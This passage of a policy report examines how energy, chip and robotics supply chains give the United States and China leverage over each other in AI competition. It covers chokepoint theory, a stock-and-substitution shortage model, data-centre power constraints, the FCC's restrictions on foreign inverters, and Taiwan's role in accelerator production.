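# Energy, chip and robotics supply chains as national-security levers in US–China AI competition

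## How a supply dependence becomes a source of leverage

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a long chain of physical goods. Power plants and grid equipment supply electricity to data centres, large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. These computers use accelerators, which are chips built for that work. A small number of firms make accelerators from refined minerals and specialist chemicals, using extremely complex machinery. Robots, at the end of the chain, need a model to decide what to do and motors, gears and sensors to do it. The United States and China are competing to lead in AI, and each buys some of these goods from the other or from places the other could cut off.

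The United States designs the leading accelerators but relies on foreign factories to make most of them. Using figures from the early 2020s, Wilse-Samson estimates in *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* that the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Suppliers further down the chain are often Chinese. The Council on Foreign Relations task-force report *U.S. Economic Security* puts American dependence on China at 60 percent for chip chemicals, 30 percent for printed circuit boards and 70 percent for rare earths, rising to 99 percent for the heavier and scarcer ones. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong, compact magnets inside robot motors.

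China is exposed in the middle of the chain. It has refineries, magnet plants and a large power-equipment industry, but it lacks the best tools for making chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Much of the remaining equipment comes from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research and from Japan's Tokyo Electron. Synopsys, Cadence and a unit of Siemens dominate chip-design software. Chinese leaders are aware of this weakness. *Chained to China*, a chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping urged the country to "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" to deter foreigners from cutting off China's own supplies.

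### Weaponised interdependence

Most trade dependence gives nobody any power. Americans import nearly all their coffee and bananas, but as Wilse-Samson points out, other growers would sell them more if one refused, and no industry would stop. Earlier scholars, above all Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, looked mainly at pairs of countries. A country was vulnerable if it bought an essential good from another and had no substitute. But Keohane and Nye expected such vulnerabilities to run in both directions and to even out over time as new connections filled the gaps.

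In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) trace leverage to the shape of the whole network, meaning the firms or places in it (nodes) and the connections between them (ties). Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties. Large nodes also have lower costs and learn faster because they handle more business. The result is a few hubs on which many other nodes depend. Businesses build these networks for efficiency, not foreign policy, but a government with authority over a hub can use that dependence as leverage.

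A government can use a hub that others depend on as leverage in two ways. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everyone. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In both cases, the government needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that allow it to give the hub orders.

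Much of the paper's evidence concerns the second requirement. The paper compares SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative whose messages tell banks to move money, with the internet. By 2016 some 11,000 financial institutions used SWIFT, and the United States and its European allies, when they agreed, could both read its traffic and expel a country's banks from it. On the internet, Washington could oblige American companies to hand over data but had no legal means to order them to cut another country off. The United States had the same army and market in both cases, so size alone can't explain the difference.

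Both of Farrell and Newman's cases concern messages. They mention supply chains only in passing, and they exempt markets in commodities with many suppliers. TSMC still fits their theory quite well, because chip designers tailor their designs to its processes and toolmakers give priority to its factories, which makes it even harder for customers to leave. Rare earths fit less well. By Wilse-Samson's figures, China mined about 60 percent of the world's ore but processed around 85 percent of it, and that concentration owes a good deal to subsidies and to a tolerance for toxic waste that Western regulators no longer shared. A government helped build this hub, and another government could in principle pay to build a rival, which is harder to imagine for SWIFT.

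The requirement for domestic institutions carries over better to supply chains. In 2010, after a collision between Chinese and Japanese vessels near disputed islands, China informally stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan, but smugglers kept selling, which showed that it could not fully control its own exporters. According to USCC, the state then cut the number of producers from more than 100 to six by 2016, and a 2020 law brought its scattered export rules into one system. China was already the hub of rare-earth supply in 2010, but it needed another decade to build the institutions that could control exports.

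Goods, unlike messages, can also be stockpiled, a difference Farrell and Newman had no reason to consider. A bank cut off from SWIFT loses the service that day, but a motor factory that loses its magnet supplier can still use any magnets in its warehouse.

### What makes a lever usable

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain so concentrated that whoever controls it can stop the steps after it. Market share is only a rough guide to where chokepoints are, because the share that matters is the one at the narrowest step. A new mine in Australia, for example, does little for a buyer if the ore still goes to a Chinese refinery. USCC adds that a dominant supplier may also be able to intimidate alternative suppliers, in which case buyers can't use their capacity.

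Concentration matters little if buyers can switch quickly. Substitution time is how long a buyer needs to replace a lost supplier at the required quality and volume, and in this chain it takes years. Wilse-Samson estimates that a factory for advanced chips costs $15–20 billion and takes three to five years to build and test. After 2010, Japan, the one country that took the risk seriously, committed about $1.2 billion to foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. According to USCC, its dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from over 90 percent to 60 percent in roughly fifteen years.

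The less stock a buyer holds, the sooner a supply cut-off hurts it. Buyers usually have little stock cover, meaning the number of days or months their inventory would last at normal rates of use, because inventory ties up money and, after decades of just-in-time manufacturing, firms are used to holding as little as they can.

Whether a government restricts exports also depends on what it would lose by doing so. USCC's six conditions for vulnerability and Wilse-Samson's four describe the buyer's position and leave out the supplier's losses, although USCC does say that economic constraints may hold Beijing back. A government that stops exports gives up the revenue, which may be bearable when the input is cheap and the product that needs it is expensive. It also gives customers a reason to switch suppliers permanently. After Beijing announced sweeping rare-earth controls in the autumn of 2025,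 the European Union's chamber of commerce in China surveyed its members, and The Signal's *An age of coercion* (2026) reports that one in three said they were looking to move their sourcing elsewhere. Those firms may find no other supplier. Still, each restriction weakens the government's leverage somewhat, because it persuades more buyers to pay for an alternative.

### How long a shortage lasts

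Simple arithmetic ties these conditions together. Let C be the buyer's stock cover in months, r the share of normal supply that continues after the cut, and T the substitution time in months. Each month the buyer uses one month's worth of the good and receives r of it, so the stock shrinks by 1 − r. The stock therefore lasts C/(1 − r) months. From then until the substitute arrives the buyer is short, and the shortage lasts

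T − C/(1 − r) months.

If that number is zero or negative, the substitute arrives in time and there is no shortage.

A buyer that has three months of stock (C = 3), keeps 40 percent of normal supply (r = 0.4) and needs two years to find a replacement (T = 24) will run out of stock after 3/0.6 = 5 months. For the remaining 19 months, it runs at 40 percent of its normal rate, so it loses 0.6 × 19 = 11.4 months' worth of normal use. In general, the loss is (1 − r)T − C whenever there is a shortage.

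| Case | C | r | T | Stock lasts (months) | Shortage (months) | Normal use lost (months' worth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 0.4 | 24 | 5 | 19 | 11.4 |
| Twice the stock | 6 | 0.4 | 24 | 10 | 14 | 8.4 |
| Half the substitution time | 3 | 0.4 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Nothing gets through | 3 | 0 | 24 | 3 | 21 | 21 |

To prevent any shortage in the starting case, the buyer would need a stockpile equal to 14.4 months of normal use, nearly five times what it has. Halving the substitution time reduces the shortage more than doubling the stockpile does, but a company can add to its stockpile much faster than it can build a refinery.

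The formula omits rationing and partial substitutes. A buyer that expects a shortage will save its stock for the most valuable uses, so the first months do less damage than the later ones. Panic buying has the opposite effect and can empty shelves before any shipment stops. New supply arrives gradually, and engineers redesign products to use less of the scarce input, whereas the formula assumes the shortage ends all at once at T. Smuggling raises r above the level the sender intended, as it did for Japan in 2010. The figures are also averages, so a firm with two weeks of stock and no connections at the licensing office shuts down long before month five.

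### Peacetime coercion and wartime loss

In peacetime the sender can adjust r. Officials can restrict supply to one country but not its neighbour, withhold magnets for weapons while approving magnets for cars, and ease the restrictions when they get what they want. USCC contrasts these calibrated controls with the full embargo that a government might impose in a conflict. Coercion depends on this control, because the target has no reason to give way unless doing so restores its supply. In 2025 Chinese controls on rare earths halted some foreign production lines, and CFR recounts that Beijing lifted the controls during trade negotiations. The threat can also work without any interruption in supply, if officials in Washington drop a measure because they fear retaliation.

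In a war, the sender can no longer adjust how much supply it withholds. If fighting or a blockade closed Taiwan's ports, its chips would stop reaching all buyers, including Chinese firms, and no official could restore the supply by issuing a permit. Supply might not recover quickly even after the war, since factories could have lost equipment or staff. In the model, r falls towards zero while T grows, because every buyer is now ordering from the same few remaining suppliers. The prospect of losing export revenue also restrains the sender less, because a government that has decided to fight has already accepted larger losses.

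A buyer facing coercion can bargain, concede or wait until the other side is no longer willing to bear its own losses. If war cuts off the supply, the buyer has to rely on its stocks and whatever alternative capacity it built beforehand. A policy that works well against coercion may therefore do very little about a wartime cutoff.

### Licences, tariffs and the Covered List

Governments exert this leverage through administrative procedures such as export licensing. An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled item abroad, and officials can grant it, refuse it or delay the decision. China's system also lets officials ask who the final user is and how the buyer's supply chain works. USCC warns that this allows Beijing to map foreign industries and find the next weak point. Gathering this information is the panopticon effect applied to goods. The United States also requires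 licences for goods other than chips. Thompson Hine (2026), a law firm, describes a temporary American rule that requires them for exports of tungsten scrap and shredded lithium-ion batteries.

Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the Commerce Department has 270 days to investigate whether imports of a product threaten national security. The president then has 90 days to decide on tariffs, other measures or no action. William Reinsch notes in *Section 232 Explained*, a column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. The process can also move quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 National Security Tariffs on Copper Imports* puts the time from the start of the investigation to the first tariff at 144 days for copper in 2025, compared with 338 days for the steel investigation that began in 2017.

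Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot get this authorisation. The FCC can add items to the list only at the direction of national-security agencies, and models it has already authorised stay on sale (FCC, 2026). The list began with named companies such as Huawei. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how it grew to restrict whole categories of foreign-made technology, which by July 2026 included drones, routers and mobile robots.

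Import barriers like these do little to stop Beijing from withholding supplies in the short term. Their supply-chain purpose is to shorten T by giving other producers a protected market in which to grow. Meanwhile, they make the input more expensive or scarcer for the firms that need it, and Reinsch thinks the Trump administration has begun to notice this problem. A Section 232 investigation found that imports of processed critical minerals threatened national security, but in January 2026 the president chose monitoring and negotiation over an immediate tariff.

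## Electricity for data centres and the equipment that delivers it

Electricity is the one input in this chain that the United States produces almost entirely for itself. Taiwan imports most of the fuel for its power stations, but no foreign government can shut down the American grid by refusing an export licence. The United States has difficulty getting enough power to new data centres quickly, and some of the equipment that would help is imported, much of it from China.

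### From the power plant to the server

Utilities that need power at any hour mostly order gas plants. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the wait for a gas turbine at three to four years, up from about 18 months in the past. As a result, building a gas plant takes at least four years instead of roughly two. The most efficient design, which uses the turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, can take six. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives an even longer wait for turbines, around five years. Very little new gas power is therefore about to arrive. Of the 86 gigawatts (GW) of US capacity additions planned for 2026, only 6.3 GW is gas, according to the Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*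 (2026). A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

Before a large power plant or a large consumer of electricity can connect to the grid, the grid operator must study how it would affect power flows elsewhere. According to the magazine Works in Progress, the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. For data centres, the IEA reports waits of five to ten years in many jurisdictions worldwide. In Texas, where demand has never exceeded 85 GW, requests to connect large loads, about three-quarters of them data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. Much of this load will never be built, but the grid operator still has to study every request, so speculative projects delay serious ones.

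Power plants need transformers to raise the voltage for long-distance transmission, and data centres need them to lower it again. The IEA puts the average wait for a transformer at two to three years, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put it at three to four years for the kind power plants use. They describe how a utility might promise a customer 500 megawatts (MW) for 2027, then delay delivery until 2029 because it is still waiting for transformers or high-voltage breakers, often without paying a penalty.

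Operators have traditionally added enough batteries and generators to keep a site running 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Some AI companies now accept more downtime. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's new AI data centres aim for only 99 percent, which allows 88 hours a year, and have no backup generators. That saves about $1 million per megawatt. Batteries are harder to leave out because they absorb swings in load, which at an AI data centre can exceed half its rated capacity within a second. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20–25 GW of battery storage by 2030.

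Some of the power also goes to cooling or is lost in the site's wiring. Engineers measure this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power entering the site divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. The best large sites have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, while older ones have 1.5 to 1.7. PUE depends mostly on the cooling system and the local climate, which are set when the owner chooses the design and the site, so a high PUE is expensive to reduce later.

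### How many accelerators a gigawatt can run

The number of accelerators a site can power is

N = P / (a × PUE),

where P is the power available to the site and a is the power each accelerator needs, including its share of the rest of the computing equipment.

Nvidia rates its B300 accelerator at about 1,400 watts. If a were only the chip's own rating, a 1 GW site with a PUE of 1.2 could run 1,000,000,000 / (1,400 × 1.2), or about 595,000 of them. This is roughly twice the realistic number, because every accelerator also needs ordinary processors, storage and network switches. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI energy use* that accelerators account for only about 40 percent of the power in an AI data centre running at its peak. Peak power is the right measure here because a site has to have enough power for its busiest moment. Each B300 then needs 1,400 / 0.4 = 3,500 watts at the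 site's connection, so 1 GW runs about 286,000. Dividing 3,500 watts by the PUE of 1.2 gives a value for a of about 2,900 watts.

By this measure, the 500 MW connection that was delayed from 2027 to 2029 would have powered about 143,000 accelerators. A site that improves its cooling enough to lower its PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 can run a third more accelerators on the same connection. The weak point in the calculation is the 40 percent, which is an average; the figure for a particular rack design could differ considerably.

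### American and Chinese supply compared

The latest official US figures are in the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). China's come from its National Energy Administration, as reported in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) and Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), and by S&P Global. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is the energy a 1 GW plant produces in 1,000 hours.

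| | United States | China | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in 2025 | 4,425 TWh generated | more than 10,000 TWh used | EIA, S&P Global |
| Capacity added in 2025, all types | 53 GW | about 540 GW | EIA, pv magazine |
| Solar added in 2025 | 27 GW | 315 GW | EIA, pv magazine |
| Coal and gas | 6.3 GW of gas planned for 2026 | about 85 GW added in 2025, mostly coal | EIA, Carbon Brief |

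The Chinese totals for all types and for coal and gas are calculated from reported growth rates, so closures are already subtracted. The Chinese figures include rooftop solar, but the American ones do not. Adjusting for either closures or rooftop solar would do little to change the ten-to-one gap.

Solar and wind made up 47 percent of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22 percent of its electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026), so capacity figures overstate its supply more than they do America's. For a data centre that runs all night, the coal and gas row is the more relevant comparison, and China's lead there is wider still. American utilities also plan to close 13 GW of coal plants by the end of 2027.

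Most of China's new power is needed to meet rising demand. The China Electricity Council, an industry body, expects demand to grow by 5–6 percent in 2026, according to Webull's *China Telecommunication Union*, a translated copy of its forecast. That is at least 500 TWh in one year. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* estimates that US demand will grow by a little over 420 TWh in five years.

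Spare capacity is harder to compare. American grid operators publish a reserve margin, the capacity they hold beyond expected peak demand. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, bought enough capacity for 2027–28 to have a margin of 14.4 percent, about 6.5 GW short of its 20 percent target. Its auction for the following year fell 6.8 GW short, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). In its 2025 assessment, cited by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, expects 13 of its 23 areas to run short of resources at some point in the next decade.

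China publishes no figure quite like this. Its power plants ran for an average of 466 hours in January and February 2026, a third of the hours available and 39 fewer than a year earlier, according to gmt8press' *The National Energy Administration released the national electricity statistics for January-February 2026* (2026). China probably does have spare power, but the amount can't be worked out from this average. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and China is building so many of them that the average will fall even if its coal plants run as much as ever.

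American data centres use more electricity than Chinese ones and draw it from a smaller power system. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that the United States accounted for 45 percent of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2024 and China for 25 percent. The world total was about 415 TWh, so data centres used around 4 percent of American electricity and 1 percent of Chinese electricity. In 2025, data centres caused about half of the growth in American electricity demand, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

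### Will power decide the AI race?

Many people have concluded from figures like these that China will win. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and told followers that "people treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025). CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls for new policies and authorities to establish American dominance in electricity supply so that the country can lead in AI.

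Grid planners count only the share of a new plant's capacity that they can rely on when the grid is under most strain, so a gigawatt of solar may count for very little. Measured this way, SemiAnalysis expects the American grid to gain barely 15 GW a year in the near future. It expects data centres to add 21 GW of demand in 2026 alone, and demand from factories and homes is growing too. In its model, the country's spare grid capacity falls below zero in 2027.

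How much new generation the United States needs depends on the demand forecast, and forecasts differ widely. SemiAnalysis forecasts that annual additions of American data-centre capacity will rise to 84 GW by 2030. The IEA expects consumption by all the world's data centres to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, an increase equal to about 53 GW of continuous demand. The first forecast measures capacity and the second average consumption, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. Epoch AI has called a total of more than 50 GW of American AI capacity plausible by 2030. SemiAnalysis tracks projects building by building and may know more, but it also sells its forecasts to clients who trade on the boom. If the IEA is nearer the truth, the United States has a serious problem connecting data centres to the grid, but a much milder problem generating enough power for them.

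In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power was less of a bottleneck than almost everyone thought. The main reason to believe this is that electricity is cheap compared with the machines that use it. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt, or $8–10 billion a year if the owner writes it off over five years. Electricity to run a gigawatt data centre at full power all year would cost about $1.6 billion even at the average household price of 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and large customers usually pay much less. The owner can therefore pay double for power with little effect on its total costs, while a year's delay would hurt it far more.

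Companies have started to build their own power plants for data centres, usually gas-fired and often with no grid connection. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for such sites. They estimate that a plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, about a tenth of the cost of the data centre itself. To avoid the wait for large turbines, developers buy fuel cells and smaller engines, and 22 manufacturers now have sizeable orders. One OpenAI campus in Texas will run on more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each.

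The site has over 2.1 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing equipment because engines break down and need servicing, and without a grid connection it needs its own spares. The IEA calculates that on-site plants must have 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the load they serve. Partly for this reason, it doubts that building on site is always quicker, and it expects only 15–27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation of the agency's work, showed 47 GW of such projects in development in the United States. The IEA's satellite tracking found that only about a fifth of projects had begun clearing land or building.

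Far more on-site power plants have been ordered than are working. Holbrook and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about on-site power, expect about 3 GW of computing capacity to be running on its own power by the end of 2026. Lenders want a signed customer before they finance a plant, customers want a credible delivery date before they sign, and developers can't offer a date without money for equipment deposits. Air permits can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Elon Musk's xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis data centre across the state line in Mississippi, which let them run for up to 12 months as temporary units without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. Elsewhere, pipelines are late and skilled workers are scarce. For the next couple of years, on-site power can cover only part of the electricity shortfall.

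Data centres could also switch off when the grid is short of power. Grid operators build enough capacity to meet demand on a few very hot or very cold days, so a customer that agrees to stay off during those hours needs much less new generation. AI companies dislike leaving such expensive machines idle, and SemiAnalysis expects them to prefer their own power plants. Yet a site designed to run 99 percent of the time already accepts 88 hours of downtime a year. If the grid operator asked it to stop for 50 hours, with some warning, the owner would lose about 0.6 percent of the year's computing, which seems worthwhile to connect two years sooner.

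Memory supply, as well as power, limits growth. The IEA cites analysts who think the world's factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Even if American firms solved their power problem, they could soon run into this memory limit.

China is the best evidence that abundant power does not decide the race, because it has the power but is not ahead in computing. In 2025 it registered 42 computing clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. If each cluster had 10,000 chips and every chip needed as much power as a B300, the clusters would draw about 1.5 GW. China added 540 GW of generating capacity the same year. The IEA also reports that many Chinese data-centre projects were cancelled after Xi Jinping and other senior officials warned of overinvestment. Cheap power lets Chinese firms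 use less efficient chips, but they still need enough chips. A power shortage in the United States delays data centres, makes them more expensive and leads owners to build some in places or countries they would not otherwise have chosen. These effects could matter a great deal if the race is close, or if China gets enough good chips to use its electricity.

### Transformers, batteries and inverters

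China can't withhold American electricity, but it can withhold equipment. The exposure differs a lot from one kind to another.

The United States imports most of its large transformers, chiefly from Mexico, South Korea and other friendly countries. Deliveries are slow because global demand is high, and China has little to do with the delays. Chinese companies do, however, make most of the world's lithium-ion cells and nearly all of the iron-phosphate cells preferred for grid storage. American developers planned to install 24 GW of grid batteries in 2026, more than a quarter of all new capacity. The IEA notes that governments have already restricted trade in batteries, their components and the minerals used in advanced power electronics.

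Inverters are the third kind. They convert the direct current that solar panels and batteries produce into the alternating current that the grid uses. Solar and batteries together made up 79 percent of the capacity that American developers planned for 2026, and nearly all of it needs inverters. *Foreign Inverter Ban* (Martin, 2026) summarises a government finding that companies headquartered in the United States supplied only 7 percent of the inverters shipped there in 2020.

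If a supplier refuses to sell this equipment, what is already installed keeps working, transformers for decades and batteries and inverters for many years. The refusal stops expansion and makes repairs difficult, so the damage builds up over months and years, which gives the buyer time to look for other suppliers or to bargain. AI companies would also be among the last to suffer. The batteries the IEA expects in all the world's data centres by 2030 amount to about what American grid developers planned to install in 2026 alone, and companies willing to pay double for power can outbid utilities for the remaining cells, which would leave ordinary customers to bear more of the shortage.

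Remote interference poses a different danger from a supply cutoff. Many inverters have an internet connection so that the manufacturer can monitor them and update their software. Someone who controls that connection could in principle switch off thousands of devices at once. The effect would arrive in seconds, so the large stocks and quick substitution that matter so much in a supply cutoff would not help. Remote interference is useful mainly in the first hours of a conflict, and is a poor tool for everyday bargaining. A supplier can refuse export licences repeatedly, but a government that sabotages a grid has committed something close to an act of war, and will probably find the devices disconnected afterwards.

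### The Covered List entry for inverters

On 28 July 2026 the FCC put foreign-made inverters on its Covered List, which bars new models from sale. The national-security agencies that ordered the change gave two reasons, quoted by the FCC: dependence on foreign supply could disrupt the economy, and remote connections could let foreign firms "turn off the inverters" or collect data through them. Martin's summary adds that manufacturers, particularly in China, may also be able to push extra power onto the grid, which could damage equipment and cause an outage. In their finding, the agencies do not accuse any manufacturer of having done these things.

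The first version covered inverters from every foreign country, so companies in Japan and South Korea faced the same restriction as those in China, as did American companies that manufactured abroad, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. It did not apply to devices people had already bought or to sales to the federal government. A product was also exempt if its maker built it in the United States and domestic components made up at least 65 percent of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. Other makers could apply to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for conditional approval, but they had to submit a plan with dates for setting up or expanding production in the United States.

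Three weeks later, on 20 August, the government revised much of the entry. The new version, set out by the FCC (2026), covers only inverters designed to work in parallel with the public grid. It exempts inverters that qualify for a federal manufacturing tax credit, which excludes products made with material help from certain foreign entities. The July text seemed to cover only wireless connections, but the new one also covers wired ones. The law firm Steptoe reads the revised entry as substantially narrower in reach but stricter for the inverters it still covers.

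The entry protects against interference slowly at best. Connected inverters already installed on roofs and in solar farms will stay there, and importers can keep bringing in authorised models, whose authorisations never expire. Manufacturers may keep sending software updates to these devices at least until January 2029. The FCC had little choice about allowing updates, since devices without them are easier to hack, but an update is also the obvious way for a hostile manufacturer to take control of a device. A rule about software and remote access for both old and new devices would address the danger more directly than a rule about where devices are made.

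The exemption for off-grid inverters rests on the Department of War's reasoning that a device with no connection to the grid can cause only local trouble, which the owner can manage. This is true for a cabin or a farm, but not for a large AI campus. An off-grid campus with 1.4 GW of computing equipment could contain about 480,000 accelerators by the calculation above, and trouble on that scale would matter well beyond the site.

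The supply-chain reason is even weaker in the short run. Martin notes that the government restricted the supply of inverters to prevent a disruption of that supply. A protected market may eventually bring new American factories, but until then, a rule that treats Japanese and Chinese products alike makes the Chinese ones harder to replace.

### Permits, federal land and local opposition

The usual proposal for easing the American shortage is to speed up permits and grid connection. PJM's experience suggests that faster connection won't achieve much without faster permits. About 57 GW of projects there have completed the grid studies and have signed or been offered a connection agreement. But since 2020, projects totalling 24 GW have collapsed after signing agreements and before producing any power, more than half of them gas. Permitting accounted for 29 percent of the changes to project schedules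 between 2023 and early 2026, and supply-chain delays for 23 percent. A government can speed up permitting by changing a rule, but it can't shorten the wait for a turbine that way.

Changing connection rules still offers the quickest gains, because it needs no new factories. Several grid operators now ask for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, which clears out speculative requests. Works in Progress and the IEA favour faster connections for customers who will accept interruptions. The technology policy group ITIF makes a similar case in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), since many AI tasks can wait a few hours or move to another region.

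Building on federal land is a narrower remedy. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres with their own power supply. The government already owns the land, and local zoning restricts building there less. But developers still need turbines, transformers and usually a gas pipeline, and must join the same queues for them as other buyers.

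Among new power sources, solar and batteries are the fastest to build, though they take longer than developers say. In February, developers planned to add 43 GW of solar in 2026, but the EIA's November forecast implies about 31 GW. Keeping open the 13 GW of coal plants that utilities plan to retire by the end of 2027 would be quicker than building anything, but it would mean more pollution and repairs. Those plants could cover PJM's shortfall twice over, but not all of them are in the right place. Making more transformers, cells and inverters in the United States would reduce dependence on imports, but the factories take years to build and would come too late for a data centre due to open in 2027. The US aim of adding power quickly therefore conflicts with its aim of securing supply chains, because the fastest way to add power is to buy Chinese batteries.

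All of these plans also depend on local acceptance. Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States that Kauf's presentation examined, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to a count that the IEA cites. Opponents object to the effects on the local environment and on electricity prices.

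Households have some reason to worry about their electricity bills. The average household price was 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and is expected to reach 18.2 cents in 2026. Data centres are only one of the causes, and the IEA finds that extra demand can even lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs. Where capacity is short, the effect on bills depends on the market's rules. ITIF explains that utilities in some regions pay power plants a fee based on forecasts of future demand, so households can start paying for a data centre before it is built. States could make data centres pay for the plants and lines they need, which AI companies can easily afford. A developer who stays off the grid avoids the dispute over bills but has to ask the town to accept a gas plant as well as the data centre.

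## Why AI chips pass through Taiwan and what has moved to the United States

Data centres need accelerators as well as electricity, and nearly all accelerators designed in the United States are partly made in Taiwan. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona too, but accelerator wafers made there are still normally shipped across the Pacific to be finished.

### From a design to a server

Nvidia's engineers lay out the billions of transistors in its B300 accelerator and send the design files to TSMC, which turns them into masks, the master patterns for each layer of the chip. A lithography machine then projects the patterns onto a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. For the finest layers, TSMC uses ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which fire a laser at droplets of tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. ASML's nearest rivals, Nikon and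 Canon of Japan, sell only older types of lithography machine.

Printing is one of more than a thousand steps in making a chip. Over roughly three months, the fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers, repeatedly deposits materials, etches them away and measures the result. The B300 uses a 4 nm-class process. Labels like "4 nm" name generations of technology and no longer give the size of anything on the chip. Foundries make chips that other companies design. TSMC earned about 70 percent of worldwide foundry revenue in 2025, and Samsung, the next largest, earned about 7 percent.

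Each B300 processor needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korean companies. SK Hynix and Samsung had about four-fifths of sales in 2025. The American company Micron had most of the rest, though it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. SK Hynix buys the bottom layer of each stack in its newest generation of memory from TSMC, so Korean memory now also depends partly on a Taiwanese fab.

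Advanced packaging joins the processor to the memory. TSMC's main version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin connecting layer with far denser wiring than a circuit board could hold, then mounts the assembly on a base. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan and outsources some of it, mainly to the Taiwanese company ASE. The packages are getting larger. In a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, published in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei described mass production of packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. He thought no other company could do this yet.

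Taiwanese firms also do much of the testing, on machines from Japan's Advantest and America's Teradyne. The finished accelerators then go to a server assembler, most often a Taiwanese company such as Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron. Many of the Taiwanese assemblers' factories are in Mexico and some are in Texas. The common claim that Taiwan makes 90 percent of AI servers is based on the nationality of the company, not the location of the factory.

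| Step | Taiwan | Largest other producer | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest lithography machines | none | Netherlands, 100% | sales, by maker |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC, about 70% | Samsung, about 7% | revenue in 2025, all processes old and new |
| Processors below 10 nm | 69% | South Korea, 31% | factory capacity in 2022, by location |
| High-bandwidth memory | no large Taiwanese maker | South Korea, about 80% | sales in 2025, by company |
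| Packaging and testing | just under 30% | China, about 30% | capacity in 2022 for every kind of chip, by location |
| AI server assembly | about 90% | American firms such as Supermicro | output, by company, wherever the factory is |

No reliable public figure exists for the packaging of accelerators alone, where Taiwan's share is far higher than its share of packaging in general.

### What "90 percent of advanced chips" measures

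Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's factory capacity for processors below 10 nm in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8 percent, according to a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's lobby group, and the Boston Consulting Group. This best-known figure about Taiwan measures factory capacity by location, though many people now quote it as TSMC's share of all advanced chips. It excludes memory chips, as well as Intel, because the company's best process at the time was called 10 nm.

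Three years later the same two organisations put Taiwan's share at 69 percent and South Korea's at 31 percent for 2022. These figures also combine several generations of chips. The definition of "advanced" includes 7 nm chips, although TSMC began selling those in 2018. In the third quarter of 2026, they brought in only 10 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, while its 3 nm and 2 nm chips brought in 41 percent.

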